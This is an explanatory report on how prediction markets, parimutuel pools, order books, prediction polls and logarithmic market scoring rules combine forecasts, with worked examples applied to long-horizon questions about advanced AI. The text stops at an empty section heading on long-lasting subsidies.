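# Choosing aggregation mechanisms for long-horizon questions about advanced AI

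## The choice of mechanism and the questions it has to serve

An aggregation mechanism is a set of rules for combining many people's beliefs into one probability, or into a distribution over dates or quantities. The best known is the prediction market, in which people trade claims on future events and outsiders read the price as a forecast. The idea goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices pool scattered knowledge that no central planner could collect. Prediction markets have a good record on elections. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls across five American presidential elections, in which the market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

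Questions about advanced AI, such as when systems will reach some level of ability and what will follow, often have no fixed resolution date or agreed outcome. The answer may be decades away or may depend on a word that experts define differently. A mechanism that works for forecasting an election, which has a fixed date and nearly always an agreed winner, can fail on such questions, and the mechanisms in use fail in different ways.

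### Four families of mechanism

In a parimutuel pool, the usual arrangement at racetracks, all stakes go into one pot, and those who bet on the outcome that occurs share the pot in proportion to their stakes. If $100 of a $1,000 pot is on one outcome, each dollar bet on it would return $10, which implies a probability of 10%. The parimutuel studies cited in *SoK* (2025), a survey of market designs, cover racetracks, lotteries and horse racing on a blockchain. Those bets settle quickly, so the studies offer little direct guidance on bets that take five years to settle.

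An order book lets buyers and sellers post the prices they will accept, and a trade takes place when a buyer's price meets or exceeds a seller's. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, work this way. Every buyer needs a seller, and when few people trade, the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price can be too wide for the market price to be very informative.

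A market scoring rule supplies the missing counterparty. A sponsor subsidises an automated trader that always quotes a price and pays each participant for improving the forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the design, and his logarithmic version, the LMSR, caps the sponsor's loss however much people trade. Polymarket began with an automated trader and later switched to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains the switch by arguing that the subsidy is worth its cost while counterparties are scarce, but that once enough traders arrive, they can quote prices to each other. The mechanism used in the busiest markets is therefore a poor guide to choosing one for a question that attracts few traders.

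In a prediction poll, people state probabilities without trading, an organiser scores them against what happens, and a formula combines the answers. The website Metaculus runs public polls of this type. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes another poll, LEAP, which is held monthly with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Ordinary surveys of AI researchers are similar but usually unscored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among their weaknesses, and suggests that surveying the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

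### Prices, scores and calibration

*Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) defines the standard contract as one that pays $1 if an event happens by a set time and nothing otherwise. Its two sides are YES and NO. Someone who gives the event a 10% chance expects a YES contract to pay ten cents on average, so they break even if they buy it at that price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) use this break-even condition in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* to justify reading a price as the market's consensus belief.

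A market price gives only an approximate probability. On the page for Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a YES contract on a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a NO contract 37.3 cents. Buying both would have cost $1.056 for a certain payout of $1. Buying NO at 37.3 cents amounts to selling YES at 62.7 cents, and the displayed probability, 65.5%, is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. Researchers also dispute whose belief a price represents. As Maresca recounts, Charles Manski showed in 2006 that when risk-neutral traders disagree, the price only narrows down the range in which their average belief lies. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that under a common assumption about risk aversion (logarithmic utility), the price equals the average belief, weighted by each trader's budget.

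The running example is an invented question. At the end of 2026, a sponsor asks whether an AI system will meet a stated threshold by 31 December 2031. Informed people all put the probability at 10%, and safe savings earn 4% a year. At that rate, savings grow by about 22% in five years, so a dollar due at the end of 2031 is worth about 82 cents at the end of 2026. The 10% is assumed so that we can measure how far a mechanism's output differs from what people actually believe.

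Suppose the sponsor runs a prediction poll and pays people by their scores. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Two such rules dominate. The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast, so someone who states 10% scores 0.01 if the threshold goes unmet and 0.81 if a system meets it, and lower is better. (Some studies add the squared errors on YES and NO together, which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.) The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. For a person who privately believes 10%, the expected results are these:

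| Stated probability | Brier if YES | Brier if NO | Expected Brier | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 | −0.346 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | −0.325 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.1000 | −0.362 |

Under both rules, forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *p* and states *r* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The last term is zero only when *r* equals *p*. Absolute error does not reward honesty in this way. Under it, our forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.18 from stating 10% and only 0.10 from stating zero, and so would do best to call the event impossible.

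The two proper scoring rules diverge for probabilities near 0 or 1. A forecaster who states 1% for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for stating 10%, whereas the logarithmic score falls from −2.3 at 10% to −4.6 at 1% and keeps falling without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. The table also shows how weak the incentive for honesty can be. A forecaster who believes 10% but states 5% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0025, which is little reason to work carefully on a question that will stay open for five years.

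Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a forecaster puts at 10% should occur. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single outcome is consistent with many probabilities. If no system meets the threshold by 2031, for example, that result is consistent with a forecast of 1%, 10% or 30%. Calibration is also only part of accuracy. Someone who answers 10% to every question in a set where a tenth come true is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others.

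An order book pays traders for being on the right side of the price, which is slightly different from rewarding a good score, so profit alone doesn't establish accuracy. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the true probability is 60%, the market price is 50 cents and a forecaster believes the probability is 90%. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market, but would still gain an average of ten cents on every YES contract, because the true probability is also above the price. Gu and colleagues also show that forecasters with better scores than the market can lose money under common betting strategies.

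### Four kinds of question about AI

Some questions concern a measurable threshold within two years. Kalshi listed contracts on which company's model would lead the coding table of LiveBench, a public benchmark, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. The rules name the site, the column and the hour, and exclude later revisions. According to a Chinese-language report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), bids on Anthropic stood near 60 cents in late August, while an eight-member panel's median forecast gave the company a 35% chance. The disagreement is large, but the outcome will be known within months. Even with rules this specific, a reader could overlook that all nine contracts expire worthless if an unlisted company comes top. The panel gave that outcome a 9.5% chance.

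A measurable threshold five to ten years away is harder to word. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The middle half of the distribution ran from before 2030 to August 2045. Tetlock and Karger report that the experts in LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Both forecasts date from before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems produced such proofs, about nine years earlier than the Metaculus median. The exact wording immediately became important, because Metaculus requires a system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, whereas LEAP counts substantial assistance.

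A question about whether AI will pass a threshold also depends on a test that can still measure it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the estimate for one new model was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, so nobody could have said with confidence whether it had passed 24 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In November it added much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue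 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Anyone who had written a contract on the old tasks would now have to decide whether results on the new ones count.

With a contested concept the difficulty is there from the start. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do, and each platform has had to pick its own test:

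- Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of a Metaculus question, includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. On the original, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median stood at 2030 in early 2025.
- The LEAP organisers asked whether more than half of their own panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050.
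- The contract on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. The price put the chance of that before 2030 at 44%.

These three estimates are for the dates of different events. A press release could settle the OpenAI contract without any change in what machines can do.

Finally, some outcomes would leave nobody to pay. In 2022, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A self-interested buyer should refuse a YES contract on extinction at any price, whatever the true probability, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout. Scoring rules have the same problem. The forecaster can only receive the score for NO, which under the Brier rule is *r*², where *r* is the reported probability of extinction, so the best report is zero. A scoring rule that is otherwise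 proper therefore stops being proper when one of the two outcomes removes the person it was meant to reward. Lesser catastrophes raise a milder version of the problem, because the exchange or the currency may not survive them.

### Five tests, and what distance does to them

Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price far. Prediction markets as a whole have plenty of it. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Little of that money goes to questions like the ones above. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, written early in 2026, put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume. It suggested that the exchanges may not have the right questions, since many of those that matter, such as whether scaling will lead to AGI, are distant or hard to resolve. Distant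 questions also attract fewer traders because the money stays locked up until the question resolves. Polls don't lock up money, but they still need people's attention, and the Millennium Prize question on Metaculus had drawn only 17 forecasters.

Discounting is the effect of a late payout on what people will do today. In Maresca's example, a trader sees a contract at 50 cents and believes it is worth 60. The expected gain is ten cents whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years. Over five years that is an expected return of 20%, with a large chance of losing everything, while a bond at 4% a year returns nearly 22% safely. A sensible trader buys the bond, so the mispricing stays. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which narrows the gap but does not help someone whose alternative is the stock market. In a poll, prizes and reputation are delayed in the same way.

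Manipulators can try to change the price, the outcome, or the official record of the outcome. One case in Astral Codex Ten involved a war map that briefly showed a Ukrainian town as captured, just in time to settle a contract. The event soon exposes a false price on a near-term question, but a false price on a distant question can last for years, and creating one costs less in a thin market. AI questions add a conflict of interest, since the companies building the systems may also control the announcement or test that decides the answer.

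Resolution risk is the chance that the official decision differs from what traders or forecasters thought they were predicting. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) argues that a market can function only if somebody trusted turns events into an unambiguous result. This gets harder over long horizons, as benchmarks saturate, platforms close, and words such as "independently" take on meanings no one had in mind when the question opened. If traders in the running example see a 10% chance of a wrong or arbitrary ruling, that chance is as large as the probability they are trying to express.

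Accuracy, measured by calibration and scores, is the main goal, and it is the hardest of the five to check over long horizons because checking requires outcomes. Surveys of AI researchers show the difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a median date of 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023, and leaves open whether the shift reflects real evidence or a long-standing habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Remedies are just as slow to test. Kalshi began paying interest on positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market with a horizon of more than about a year and a half had both opened and resolved under the new policy, so Maresca used simulated traders instead.

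## Theory: betting pools and order books

A parimutuel pool divides the whole pot among the winning bettors in proportion to their bets. Pennock (2004), in *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*, gives an example with $800 bet on outcome A and $200 on outcome B. Each dollar on A returns $1.25 if A occurs, and each dollar on B returns $5 if B does. American racetracks keep about 20% of the pot, so their payouts are lower. The organiser only moves money from losers to winners, so it runs no risk, and anyone can bet at any time without finding someone to take the other side.

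The rule's weakness is that it ignores timing. A dollar staked on the first day earns as much as a dollar staked in the last minute, and Pennock gives two reasons why people should wait. News may change which side they want, and the payout rate keeps moving until the pool closes, so late bettors have a better idea of what they will get. Early bettors can't make up for this by selling at a profit later. If the rules let people cancel bets, every dollar staked is worth exactly a dollar until the close, and nobody would pay more for it.

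Early bets also reveal information to other bettors. Suppose a pool on the running example holds $900 on NO and $100 on YES, matching the 10% chance that everyone assigns to YES, and one person learns something that raises the chance to 30%. If they bet $50 on YES a minute before closing, each winning dollar pays $7, and the expected return is $2.10 per dollar. If they bet in the first year, other people have four years to notice the bet or learn the same fact. Once those people have brought YES up to 30% of the pot, a winning dollar pays $3.33 and the expected return is $1 per dollar, so the early bettor expects no profit.

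Everyone in a five-year pool can choose when to bet, and money held back can earn interest in the meantime, so it makes sense to wait until the end of 2031. Until then, the pot would be small, and its odds would reflect the views of whoever happened to bet early. By the last day, most people will know whether a system has met the threshold, so the odds become informative too late to be useful as a forecast.

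This argument is based on the payout rule, but some people bet early for fun. Pennock also cites evidence that pools combine information well at racetracks and in the laboratory, but only for a single moment. A sponsor who wants updates could run a series of short pools, though each would have less money in it and people would still wait until the end to bet. Closing each pool at a random moment would reduce the waiting. The sponsor could also stop taking bets in January 2027 and pay out five years later, but this would produce only one forecast, and bettors couldn't get their money back early.

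### The parimutuel consensus mechanism

In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale worked out where the odds in a betting pool would settle if all bettors kept moving their money to the side that looked better to them. Freeman and Pennock's *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* studies a mechanism that goes directly to those final odds. Each person states a probability and a stake, and a proxy bets for them, switching sides as the odds change, until the switching stops. This produces a single price at which people with higher probabilities buy YES contracts, people with lower probabilities buy NO contracts, and the two sides balance.

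In one of Freeman and Pennock's examples, four people assign an event probabilities of 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and have $1, $1, $3 and $6 to bet. The price settles at 60 cents. The person at 80% spends $6 on ten YES contracts. The people at 30% and 50% each buy two and a half NO contracts at 40 cents. The person at 60% is indifferent at this price and spends $2 on the five NO contracts still needed to match the ten YES contracts. The $10 collected pays $1 for each of the ten winning contracts, whichever way the question resolves. If the person at 30% had believed 1% instead, the price would still have been 60 cents. Eisenberg and Gale had already noticed that some bettors may have no effect on the odds.

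The case for the mechanism rests on six properties that people might want from any system of betting:

- Anonymity: payouts don't depend on who the bettors are.
- Individual rationality: nobody who bets truthfully expects to lose money.
- Budget balance: the organiser makes neither a profit nor a loss.
- Sybilproofness: nobody gains by splitting their stake among several accounts.
- Pareto optimality: no side bet remains that would help someone without harming anyone else.
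- Envy-freeness: nobody would prefer another person's bet that they could have afforded.

Freeman and Pennock prove that only the parimutuel consensus mechanism has all six properties, provided that bettors with the most extreme forecasts don't hold too much of the money. Anonymity, sybilproofness and envy-freeness together require all YES buyers to pay one price and all NO buyers another. Budget balance requires the two prices to add up to $1. Individual rationality means that each person bets on the side they consider cheap, and Pareto optimality means that they bet their whole stake. Only one pair of prices then balances the two sides.

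The mechanism is not incentive compatible, because telling the truth is not always best for each person whatever the others do. Freeman and colleagues had already proved that no mechanism can combine incentive compatibility with individual rationality, Pareto optimality and an organiser who never loses money. The theorem does not rule out mechanisms whose sponsor is willing to lose some money, such as market scoring rules.

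Lying can be profitable in a betting pool. In a three-person example, people with $1 each put the probability of YES at 40%, 66.7% and 80%. If all are honest, the price is 66.7 cents, and the person in the middle pays what they think YES is worth, so their expected profit is zero. If that person reports 60% instead, the price drops to 60 cents, and they spend 50 cents on five-sixths of a YES contract. They value that holding at 55.6 cents, so the lie earns them an expected 5.6 cents. It also lowers the pool's forecast by almost seven percentage points.

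Freeman and Pennock tested how often bettors could gain by misreporting, using real forecasts of 1,643 American football matches and generated stakes. With between 64 and 1,574 people per match and a realistic spread of wealth, only 55 of the 82,150 bettors they checked could gain, and those 55 had stakes averaging almost 119 times the mean. With ten people per match, about 10% could gain, and with fifty, under 2%. The small groups are the better guide for AI questions, given that the Millennium Prize question on Metaculus drew 17 forecasters. However, the simulated bettors who misreported knew everyone else's report, which real bettors would not.

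A bigger problem is that the model assumes each person's belief stays fixed, whereas people following an AI question will keep learning for five years. A proxy saves its owner from watching the odds, but it can't act on news its owner hasn't heard, so people still have a reason to wait before betting.

### Dynamic parimutuel markets

Pennock's 2004 paper proposed a pool that rewards early bets. It works in four steps:

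1. A sponsor seeds the pool with some money on both sides, because the price formula doesn't work for an empty pool.
2. Bettors buy shares in YES or NO from an automated seller. The more people have bought of one side, the more its next share costs.
3. A holder who wants to leave must find another trader to buy the shares, or hedge by buying the other side. The automated seller never runs out of shares, but it doesn't buy them back.
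4. After resolution, the holders of the winning side divide the money equally per share. The payoff per share therefore remains unknown until betting ends.

Pennock considered several price formulas. Yahoo and the forecasting site Manifold later used a simple one, which also lets traders sell shares back at the formula's price. If traders hold *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, the pot contains √(*y*² + *n*²) dollars, the next YES share costs *y*/√(*y*² + *n*²), and the implied probability of YES is *y*²/(*y*² + *n*²). Here is the running example, seeded at 10%, with two people who buy YES one after the other:

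| State of the pool | YES shares | NO shares | Pot | Implied probability | Next YES share costs | A YES share would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 100 | 300 | $316 | 10% | $0.32 | $3.16 |
| After Ann buys 100 YES for $44 | 200 | 300 | $361 | 31% | $0.55 | $1.80 |
| After Ben buys 200 YES for $139 | 400 | 300 | $500 | 64% | $0.80 | $1.25 |

If YES occurs, Ann receives $125, or $2.82 for each dollar spent, and Ben receives $250, or $1.79 per dollar. An ordinary pool would have paid them both the same rate. When Ann bought her shares, they would have paid $180, but Ben's purchase reduced that by $55, so she could not know when she bet how much she would receive if YES occurred.

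Lin and Chen's *Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets* shows that this uncertainty can make the implied probability misleading. If the answer becomes known before the pool closes, people buy the winning side until its implied probability is near 100%, and each winning share then pays only about $1. In the seeded pool above, someone who believes 10% and plans to hold to the end would expect about 10 cents from a YES share that costs 32 cents, and 90 cents from a NO share that costs 95 cents. They should buy neither, and under Lin and Chen's formula the same is true at any implied probability between 1% and 19%. The pool could therefore show 18% for years while everyone believed 10%. Closing the pool before the answer is known reduces the distortion, but the forecast then stops updating.

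Lin and Chen also found cases in which an early trader does better by bluffing, that is, by buying less than their information warrants so that the next trader draws the wrong conclusion and the payoff per share stays high. Someone who trades only once in an order book or with a market scoring rule has no such incentive. Pennock had already recognized part of the problem. He could infer a probability from the prices only by assuming that the current payoff per share is the best estimate of the final one, and he could not prove that rational trading would make this true.

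Yahoo and the publisher O'Reilly Media tried the design in March 2005 in the Tech Buzz Game, where players used pretend money to predict which technologies people would search for. Chen, Pennock and Kasturi report in *An Empirical Study of Dynamic Pari-mutuel Markets* that in the second week players found a way to profit without risk from the original price formula, and prices in some markets fell towards zero. Yahoo paused the game and reopened it on 1 April with the formula above, under which a bet on the correct outcome never loses money.

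When the contest ended in July, the prices implied a search share within 10 percentage points of the real one for 162 of 305 technologies, and were off by 50 or more for 21. Players could see the current search shares throughout, so these figures don't show how much the trading added. The game's second phase is more informative because, when prices implied a share above or below the current one, the share tended to move in that direction over the following weeks. This is modest evidence that the design can work over weeks with pretend money, but it doesn't test how people behave when the payoff is years away.

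Manifold, where users write their own questions and bet in the site's own currency, began with the same formulas, which Grugett sets out in *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets’ Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system*. In a grant application, *ACX Grant*, Grugett, Grugett and Chen explained that an automated trader suits questions with few bettors because nobody has to take the other side of each bet. Manifold dropped the design for new yes/no questions from 15 March 2022 but kept it for the time being for questions with many possible answers. The replacement is another automated trader. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, its benefit is that the payout is fixed at the time of purchase, so 100 YES shares always return 100 units of the currency if the answer is YES.

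A later proposal, Manifold's *Converting DPM Markets to a Fixed Payout System*, would start a question as a dynamic pool and convert the shares into ordinary $1 contracts once people have bet enough money. In the example above, Ann's 100 shares would become 125 YES contracts, worth $125 if YES occurs, which is what the pool would have paid. The YES shares would become 500 contracts in total, as would the NO shares, so the $500 pot would cover either result. Until the conversion, though, early bettors would face the same uncertainty as Ann.

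### How an order book works

An order book fixes the payout from the start. Buyers offer prices called bids, sellers offer prices called asks, and the spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask. Unmatched orders stay in the book. The exchange only matches buyers with sellers, so it takes no risk on the outcome.

As with the Polymarket prices earlier, buying one side amounts to selling the other, so a bid of 4 cents for YES is also an offer to sell NO at 96 cents. A bid of 18 cents for YES can therefore meet a bid of 82 cents for NO. The exchange holds the two buyers' combined dollar as collateral and gives each of them their contract.

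This invented order book for the running example has only four orders:

| Order in YES | Contracts | Same order in NO |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at 35¢ | 60 | Buy at 65¢ |
| Sell at 18¢ | 40 | Buy at 82¢ |
| Buy at 4¢ | 100 | Sell at 96¢ |
| Buy at 2¢ | 500 | Sell at 98¢ |

The midpoint between the best bid and the best ask is 11 cents, which is close to the 10% that everyone believes only by luck. If someone spends $7.20 on the 40 contracts at 18 cents, the best ask becomes 35 cents and the midpoint jumps to 19.5 cents. If someone else then sells 100 contracts at 4 cents, for $4, a website that displays the last trade would show a probability of 4%, and one that displays the midpoint would show 18.5%. After these two trades, totaling $11.20, neither figure is a good measure of what informed people think.

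An order book rewards people for acting early. Someone who buys YES at 10 cents before news spreads can sell at a profit as soon as the price rises to 30 cents, whereas a bettor in a parimutuel pool has to wait for the outcome. Being able to sell early matters a great deal on a five-year question, but it depends on finding a buyer at 30 cents. Pennock describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which traders prefer markets where they can trade easily, but trading is easy only where there are already many traders.

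Someone who believes 10% could close the gap by posting a bid at 9 cents and an ask at 11, but risks losing money because the people who accept these orders may know more. Suppose a seller asks 12 cents for YES. Four buyers in five know nothing special, so contracts sold to them are worth 10 cents. The fifth has seen unpublished test results that make the contract worth 40 cents. The average contract sold is then worth 16 cents, so the seller loses 4 cents on each and must raise the ask to 16 cents to break even. If half the buyers had seen the results, the ask would have to be 25 cents. If all had, it would have to be 40 cents, which would leave the informed buyers no profit.

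Informed traders therefore need less informed counterparties. These could be people betting for fun or out of overconfidence, or hedgers, who accept a poor price because the trade insures them against a loss. If everyone trades only to profit from superior information, anyone who receives an offer has reason to suspect that the other side knows more. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey formalized this reasoning in their 1982 no-trade theorem. Lin and Chen point out that a subsidy can get around the theorem, because traders are then no longer competing only for each other's money.

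Yahoo gave human players in the Tech Buzz Game less informed counterparties by letting 100 robots trade at random to increase activity. Chen and colleagues report that, on average, the robots lost $11,615 each in pretend money and the 4,819 human players gained $1,853 each. In total, the robots lost about $1.2 million and the humans gained about $8.9 million, so most of the humans' profit probably came from the $10,000 in dividends that each of the 47 markets received every week. An order book for a long-horizon AI question normally has no such dividends, and its few traders are likely to be specialists with good reason to be wary of one another.

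### What the price means when traders disagree

Charles Manski's objection to reading a price as the average belief applies even to a busy order book. If traders have limited budgets and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit, they put everything they have on whichever side looks underpriced, however small the advantage. The price then depends on how many traders are on each side and reflects little of how strongly they hold their views.

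Imagine 100 traders with $10 each. If ten of them want YES and ninety want NO, the price must be 10 cents. At that price the ten spend $100 on 1,000 YES contracts, and the ninety spend $900 on 1,000 NO contracts at 90 cents. Two very different crowds would produce this result:

- Ten traders believe 11% and ninety believe the event is impossible. The average belief is 1.1%.
- Ten traders are certain that the event will happen and ninety believe 9%. The average belief is 18.1%.

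If traders have equal budgets, the price equals the share of traders whose probability is higher than the price. For a price π, their average belief can then lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². A price of 10 cents is consistent with averages from 1% to 19%, and a price of 50 cents with averages from 25% to 75%. The dynamic pool also gave a range of 1% to 19%, but there everyone believed 10% and the displayed figure could vary. The range of average beliefs matters most when people disagree widely, as they do about AI.

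The reply by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz assumes logarithmic utility, under which the same loss hurts more the less money a person has left, so traders don't stake everything on a small advantage. Freeman and Pennock note that such a bettor does best by dividing their money among the outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Someone with $10 who believes 11% puts $1.10 on YES and $8.90 on NO. (In an order book they would cancel the matching pairs and hold only the difference.) When everyone does this, the share of all the money that goes on YES equals the average belief, and so does the price. The price is therefore 1.1 cents in the first of the two crowds, where $11 out of $1,000 goes on YES, and 18.1 cents in the second, where $181 does.

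Under this assumption Manski's problem disappears, and Freeman and Pennock accept that risk aversion makes markets combine beliefs sensibly. But a trader with $100,000 still counts as much as a thousand traders with $100, so if the richer traders are more optimistic about AI, the price will be higher than the typical trader's belief. Both models also assume that everyone can trade freely at the market price. In the four-order book above, traders who believed 5% and 17% would each refuse every order, and neither opinion would affect the price unless they were willing to post their own orders and wait.

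## Theory: market scoring rules

A market scoring rule lets one person change the forecast without waiting for another trader. It builds on the scoring rules that organisers use in prediction polls. Those forecasters don't need a counterparty either, but a sponsor who scores ten people must pay ten rewards and then combine ten different answers.

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed that forecasters share a single scoring rule in sequence. There is always one current forecast, and anyone can replace it with their own. When the question resolves, each person receives the score of the forecast they made and pays the score of the forecast they replaced. They can't change the score of the forecast they replaced, so if the scoring rule is proper, a person who forecasts only once does best by stating what they believe.

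Suppose the sponsor of the running example opens at 50% and pays $1,000 times the logarithmic score. Three people then change the forecast, the last of them after some good news about AI:

| Change to the forecast | Payment if YES | Payment if NO |
|---|---|---|
| First person: 50% to 25% | −$693 | +$405 |
| Second person: 25% to 10% | −$916 | +$182 |
| Third person: 10% to 40% | +$1,386 | −$405 |
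| Total from the sponsor | −$223 | +$182 |

The totals equal what one person would have received for moving the forecast directly from 50% to 40%. Intermediate payments cancel out, so the sponsor's bill depends only on the opening and closing forecasts, however many people take part. The second person's payment stays the same when the third reverses the forecast, whereas in the dynamic pool Ben's purchase reduced Ann's payout. Because payments can be negative, Hanson requires people to deposit the most they could lose, which is $916 for the second person.

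### From scores to prices

The same scheme can run as an automated trader that sells YES and NO contracts. Let *q_yes* and *q_no* be the numbers sold so far, and let *C* be the money collected plus a constant. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, find *C* by requiring that contracts and scores give every trader the same profit. If the price of YES is *p*, this means that *b*·ln *p* = *q_yes* − *C* and *b*·ln(1 − *p*) = *q_no* − *C*, where *b* is the number of dollars that multiplies the score. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves only one possible formula for *C*, and the price follows from it:

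*C* = *b*·ln(e^(*q_yes*/*b*) + e^(*q_no*/*b*))

price of YES = e^(*q_yes*/*b*) / (e^(*q_yes*/*b*) + e^(*q_no*/*b*))

Anyone who buys or sells contracts pays the resulting change in *C*. This is the LMSR.

The sponsor's maximum loss also follows from the formula. Before any trades, *C* is *b*·ln 2. If the answer is NO, the sponsor owes *q_no* dollars and has collected *C* − *b*·ln 2, so the loss is *b*·ln(1 − *p*) + *b*·ln 2. The first term is never positive, so the loss cannot exceed *b*·ln 2. The same limit applies if the answer is YES. With *b* = $1,000, the maximum loss is $693. For a question with *n* possible answers that all start at the same price, the maximum is *b*·ln *n*.

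Now suppose the price is 50% and a trader who cares only about expected profit believes the probability is 10%. They buy NO until YES costs 10 cents. This takes 1,000 × ln 9, or about 2,197 contracts, and costs 1,000 × (ln 10 − ln 2), or about $1,609, an average of 73 cents each. They gain $588 if the answer is NO and lose the $1,609 if it is YES. At a 10% chance of YES, the expected gain is 0.9 × $588 − 0.1 × $1,609, or $368. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) points out that this expected gain is always *b* times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the trader's probability is from the starting price. The $1,609 stays locked up for five years, though, so a trader who could earn interest on it elsewhere would stop before the price reached 10%.

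### Choosing the size of the subsidy

A larger *b* makes the price harder to move and increases the reward for finding new information. The last three columns below show the expected gain from correcting a 50% price to 10%, the expected gain for someone who later learns that the chance is 12%, and the effect of spending $100 on YES when the price is 10%.

| *b* | Maximum loss | Gain from 50% to 10% | Gain from 10% to 12% | Price after $100 on YES |
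|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69 | $37 | $0.21 | 67% |
| $1,000 | $693 | $368 | $2.10 | 19% |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | $3,681 | $21 | 11% |

With *b* at $100, anyone with $100 to spare can make the forecast meaningless until someone corrects it. Even with *b* at $1,000, few people would read a technical report to earn $2.10.

Another design could not save the sponsor much money. At 50%, with *b* = $1,000, a trader must buy 40 contracts to move the LMSR's price by one cent. Chen and Pennock's lower bound implies that an automated trader in the broad class they study needs a maximum loss of at least $500 to offer that much liquidity at every price, compared with the LMSR's $693. They also prove that no design in this class can offer more liquidity than another at every price for the same maximum loss. One alternative they describe is more liquid than the LMSR near 0 and 100% and less liquid near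 50%, which might suit a question about an unlikely catastrophe.

A bigger subsidy can also make the forecast worse. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, divide the error into three parts:

- Sampling error exists because the traders have incomplete information. More traders reduce it, but changing *b* does not.
- Convergence error exists because the price is still moving. For a given number of trades it is larger when *b* is small, since each trader then swings the price a long way.
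- Market-maker bias exists because cautious traders stop before they have fully corrected the opening price. It grows with *b*.

The bias can be large. For example, ten traders might all put the probability at 10% but dislike risk so much that each would buy only about 220 NO contracts even if the price stayed at 50 cents. In Dudík and colleagues' model, trading that opens at 50% would stop at about 12% if *b* were $100, at 25% if it were $1,000 and at 45% if it were $10,000. The most expensive market would give the worst forecast, because these traders would not take enough risk to move its price further.

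Before choosing *b*, sponsors therefore need a rough estimate of how much money their traders will risk. Dudík and colleagues report that in practice people usually choose *b* by simulating the market. A market for a handful of AI specialists with small budgets needs a modest *b* or an opening price close to what they already believe.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) models a funder who runs an LMSR for profit alongside an order book. The funder loses money to informed traders and recovers some of it from other trades. Each addition to liquidity recovers less than the one before, which limits the most profitable amount. A sponsor who wants a forecast has reason to provide more liquidity, because the losses to informed traders pay for their information.

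### Making the subsidy last for years

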